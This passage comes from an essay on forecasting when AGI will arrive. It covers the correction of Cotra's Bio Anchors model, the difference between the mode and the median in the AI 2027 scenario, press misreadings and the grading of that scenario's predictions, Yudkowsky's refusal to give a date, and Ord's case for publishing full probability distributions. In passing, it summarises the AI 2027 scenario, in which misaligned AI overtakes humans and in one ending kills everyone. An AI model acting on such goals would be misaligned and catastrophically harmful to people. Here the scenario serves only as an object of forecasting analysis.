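The input that was wrong was therefore one of the two that Yudkowsky had said nobody knew. He had also expected a new approach to AI that no measure of algorithmic progress would capture, but Alexander sees none so far. When the analyst John Crox updated the figures in Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which also allows for AI speeding up its own development, the median moved from 2043 to 2030. Many forecasters now find 2030 believable, but AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody yet knows whether the corrected model is right or whether Cotra's original date was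 wrong.

Bio Anchors was easy to correct because Cotra had published her inputs, so Crox could replace them one at a time. The blogger Nostalgebraist had complained early on that she spent her time on the wrong inputs. Two years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research guessed that algorithmic progress would be faster than she had assumed. He also said that the model was overconfident because it used single values for such inputs.

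Cotra said she was unsure about algorithmic progress, but her probabilities didn't reflect that uncertainty, which was a serious flaw. Her model gave less than a 10% chance that AGI would arrive as early as the median date Alexander now regards as typical. A reader who ignored the caveats and used the published range would have been too confident that AGI was far away. By 2022, Cotra had moved her estimate to about 2040.

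### The likeliest year and the median year

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which AI takes over programming at an American company around the start of 2027, then speeds up AI research until AI far exceeds human ability. In one ending AI kills everyone, and in the other the company slows down and people survive. The foreword calls the story the team's "best guess" and says the goal is predictive accuracy.

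Alexander asked in Astral Codex Ten's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, whether the team really expected things to move this fast, and answered "Sort of no". Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing, and the other authors' medians were even later. Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning the team thought there was about an 80% chance of slower progress.

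They kept 2027 partly because changing it would have been a nuisance, and partly because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely single year. The most likely value is called the mode. It can come well before the median, the date by which the event has an even chance of having happened. Here is an invented distribution for the arrival of AGI:

| Year | Chance of arriving that year | Chance of having arrived by the end of it |
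|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 16% | 16% |
| 2028 | 14% | 30% |
| 2029 | 12% | 42% |
| 2030 | 10% | 52% |
| 2031 | 8% | 60% |

The other 40% is spread thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030. A forecaster with these beliefs could honestly call 2027 her best single guess while thinking it 84% likely to be wrong.

Her dates will also move later as years pass without AGI. If 2027 ends without it and she learns nothing else, she divides each remaining probability by 0.84, so the mode becomes 2028, at about 17%, and the median becomes 2031. A journalist could accurately report that she has pushed back her forecast by a year, even though her view of AI hasn't changed.

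One reader told Lifland, another author, that using the mode for the story seemed disingenuous, and that a team with medians of 2028 and 2031 should have written about 2029 or 2030. Lifland answered that any year between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles is fine if the authors are open about it, and that the story was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view. Another reader compared it to planning a project. Someone who lists the steps may count four months of work and still expect to take six, because something usually goes wrong. Similarly, events in a story where each step goes as planned will tend to happen earlier than its author's median.

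AI 2027's authors thought some of its details were unlikely, as well as its date. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that they tried to choose the most likely answer to the large questions, such as whether AI would be misaligned and how far governments would get involved. They then had to fill in details that they considered individually improbable. For example, they gave the particular goals that the AIs end up with perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. If a story has five such details, each independent and 20% likely, the chance that all five are right is about one in 3,000.

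### How the press read AI 2027

The story reached far more people than most forecasts do. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his timeline. tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* ("Is the AI apocalypse being postponed?") passed this on to Croatian readers. The article mentioned that the authors had called 2027 the most likely date, not the only possible one, but one of its subheadings said that 2027 was supposed to be the year.

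The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo runs, answered the coverage that month. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complains that several newspapers had compared the old mode with a new median, or with a model's output at median settings. Some had also attributed the default graph on the group's website to Kokotajlo, though it used Lifland's settings. The two men's median dates for AGI had in fact changed like this:

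| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The newspapers were right that both men had moved their forecasts later since publication, though Kokotajlo had moved his by less than a comparison with 2027 suggests. The group admitted that it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently, which made the mistake easy to make. In April 2026 the forecasts moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moves Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

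A note added to the scenario's foreword in November 2025 explained that 2027 was its authors' mode and that their medians were somewhat longer. Some later coverage got this right. In July 2026, the Austrian trade magazine INDUSTRIEMAGAZIN reported in its article *AI 2027* that 2027 had been the most likely single year and that the medians were later. That was 15 months after the launch. Alexander had published the same information on the first day, but in a separate post that many readers of the scenario probably never saw.

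A critic on LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI forecasters write, worried about what would happen in 2028 if people remembered a failed prophecy. Lifland called this a very reasonable concern and said the team probably should have made its uncertainty about dates clearer at launch, or rewritten the story for a later year. The critic doubted that more disclaimers would have helped, because the citations, graphs and 193 pages of supporting material made guesses look like established results.

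Yudkowsky later wrote that the title "AI 2027" had struck him as giving up credibility in 2027 for a short-term gain, but that he had kept this to himself. Kokotajlo replied that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had complained. Another commenter thought the year hardly mattered, because nobody would mind the title if AI had obviously changed the world by the end of 2027, and calling the story "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped if it hadn't.

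Critics also attacked the supporting timeline model. The blogger titotal showed that a graph the team had publicised didn't represent the model's typical path to a superhuman coder in March 2027. The authors apologised and dropped one of their arguments for expecting progress to accelerate. Another reader complained that anyone who picks the curve and then sets its parameters by intuition might as well draw it by hand. Lifland agreed that so many free parameters were a reason for distrust, but said that building the model had changed the authors' minds. It was a large part of why Kokotajlo moved his estimate from 2027 to 2028.

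Lifland had also published both the model's forecast and his own. The model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, while his was 2030 because he suspected that things were missing from the model. He writes in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that 2030 now looks more right.

### Grading the story

The scenario is specific enough for people to check. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) estimated that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A July note raised this to about 75%, and the August update gives a range of roughly 70% to 90%.

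The story was published in April 2025 and has AI take over coding about 21 months later. At 75% of the story's pace, this would take 28 months, until August 2027. At 60%, it would take 35 months, until March 2028. The range of 70% to 90% gives dates from March to October 2027. These dates assume a constant pace, but in February the authors expected slower growth in computing and staff to cause further delay.

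The pace also depends on how the predictions are averaged. In February the authors grouped their predictions by subject and got between 58% and 66%. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* explains that a plain average of all 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing, which the authors thought deserved less weight. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from the autumn of 2025, put reality about one month behind the story. One month behind after about six months is a pace of roughly 83%.

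Some of the wrong predictions have little to do with speed. The authors expected the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but by early 2026 they put the lead at at most two months. By August they had seen no sign that China had merged its AI projects, as it does in the story in mid-2026. They call their prediction that public concern would rise their biggest error, because the survey they had chosen showed no increase. A reader pointed out that nobody can grade the story's claims about whether AI systems are aligned until something goes badly wrong.

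AI 2027 describes AI passing human level in mid-2027, about 27 months after publication. The team thought slower progress was about 80% likely, so a pace below 100% of the story's doesn't show that their beliefs were wrong. If we take Kokotajlo's median of 2028 to mean the middle of that year, he expected this to take about 39 months, which is 69% of the story's pace. By the August figures, AI has moved about as fast as he expected or slightly faster, though someone who knows only the title will count the same evidence against him. The comparison is rough, and nobody could have made it if the team had published the story without any medians.

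### What "I don't know" implies

Yudkowsky's refusal to name a date came up in an argument on LessWrong about Open Philanthropy's past timelines. He criticised people who had believed in dates around 2050 and maintained that his own position had been that he didn't know. As with his antipredictions in the argument with Christiano, he was denying someone else's claim without offering a forecast of his own.

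A critic answered that Yudkowsky had implied a forecast anyway. Yudkowsky had made a bet about the end of the world that ran to 2030, and had posted about children not living to see kindergarten. He had argued hard against 2050 but, as far as the critic knew, had pushed back only once against very early dates. The critic inferred a median between 2028 and 2030. The critic also saw close to an even chance that AGI would arrive after 2037. If it did, the critic said, it would be unfair to call believers in 2050 fools, Cotra's explicit forecast would have been better than Yudkowsky's implicit one, and she would deserve credit for resisting the prominent people who expected AGI by 2027.

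Yudkowsky can reasonably be defended, because a person can show that a calculation is worthless without having a better one. Anyone who had trusted the calculation should spread their probability over more years, both earlier and later. The earlier years matter more to people who need time to prepare, so he could object more loudly to late forecasts without being confident of an early date. He had also spent years telling people to stop exchanging timelines, whether early or late.

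Even so, the critic is partly right. Yudkowsky implied no date if he meant only that Cotra's argument was bad, but if he meant that 2050 was much too late for a median, he had to give more than half his probability to earlier years, and readers can't tell how much more. In his own 2021 dialogue, he advises people who can't find a model that makes narrow predictions to put a numerical distribution on their uncertainty, and to understand that it describes their ignorance. If he had published such a distribution, the critic wouldn't have had to reconstruct one from a bet and a tweet.

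Others in the argument defended Open Philanthropy. One commenter recalled that between 2016 and 2020 the vast majority of people thought AGI was a long way off, and there were few good arguments about when it would arrive. Open Philanthropy still saw a non-trivial chance of AGI within two decades and put a lot of effort into preparing for it. The commenter thought this looked like a great decision in hindsight, and that it can be reasonable to change your mind because of even a poor argument when you have almost nothing else to go on.

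His opponent replied that people will produce poor arguments for any date, whatever the true date is. Suppose somebody is 90% likely to publish a calculation pointing to the 2050s if AGI will arrive then, and 80% likely if it won't. By Bayes's rule, seeing the calculation multiplies the odds of the 2050s by only 1.125. This is a good reason not to put much trust in a median of 2052. It is a weaker objection to what Open Philanthropy did, because a 10% or 20% chance of AGI within two decades would have justified preparing for it whether the median was 2040 or 2070.

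Yudkowsky kept to "I don't know", which gave newspapers no year to quote. His readers still inferred dates, he and his critics could only argue over what he had meant, and nobody will be able to score his accuracy when AGI arrives.

### Publishing the whole distribution

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that forecasters stop summarising their views in a single year. His example is Kokotajlo's distribution for when an AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its mode is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that such an AI will exist by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. Ord thinks almost everyone who hears "four years" will take it to mean between three and five. He also expects most people to treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining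 that nothing has happened.

A single-year forecast is also a poor basis for planning. Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential terms and finds a 28% chance of transformative AI in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A government that prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

Ord's own distribution is wider, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He argues that forecasters should have broad distributions because well-informed people still disagree, and a forecaster with a narrow distribution must think her equals are unlikely to see things more clearly than she does. This is a good reason to widen her all-things-considered view, but she can keep her independent impression narrow and publish both.

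A wide distribution of dates can also give officials an excuse. Ord warns that a minister might pick whichever date he likes, because experts consider them all credible, or might wait for the uncertainty to clear up. He compares the first mistake to that of a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. One error listed in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July 2026 interview, is treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

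However, Ord could use the distribution to judge whether there was still time to write a book, which he thinks needs about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so the risk of being too late removes only about a fifth of the book's expected value. He concluded that he had been too quick to rule out projects of this length.

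Newspapers can't fit a probability distribution into a headline. In a discussion of the essay, Ord said he didn't yet know the best way to communicate one. He suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. This is much harder to misreport than "2027", but "can't rule out" could mean a 2% chance or a 30% chance. Stating probabilities, such as a 10% chance by 2029 and an even chance by 2038, would be better because it takes no more space and lets other people score the forecast.

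Anyone judging these forecasts by their results would have to be patient. Suppose Ord and Kokotajlo were forecasting the same event, although their definitions differ. Kokotajlo gives it a 27% chance by the end of 2028, and Ord gives it about 10% by early 2029. If it hasn't happened by then, the odds shift towards Ord's view by a factor of only about 1.2. If it has, they shift towards Kokotajlo's by a factor of 2.7. AGI will arrive at most once, so a forecaster who wants to be judged before then also has to publish forecasts of smaller things that will happen sooner.
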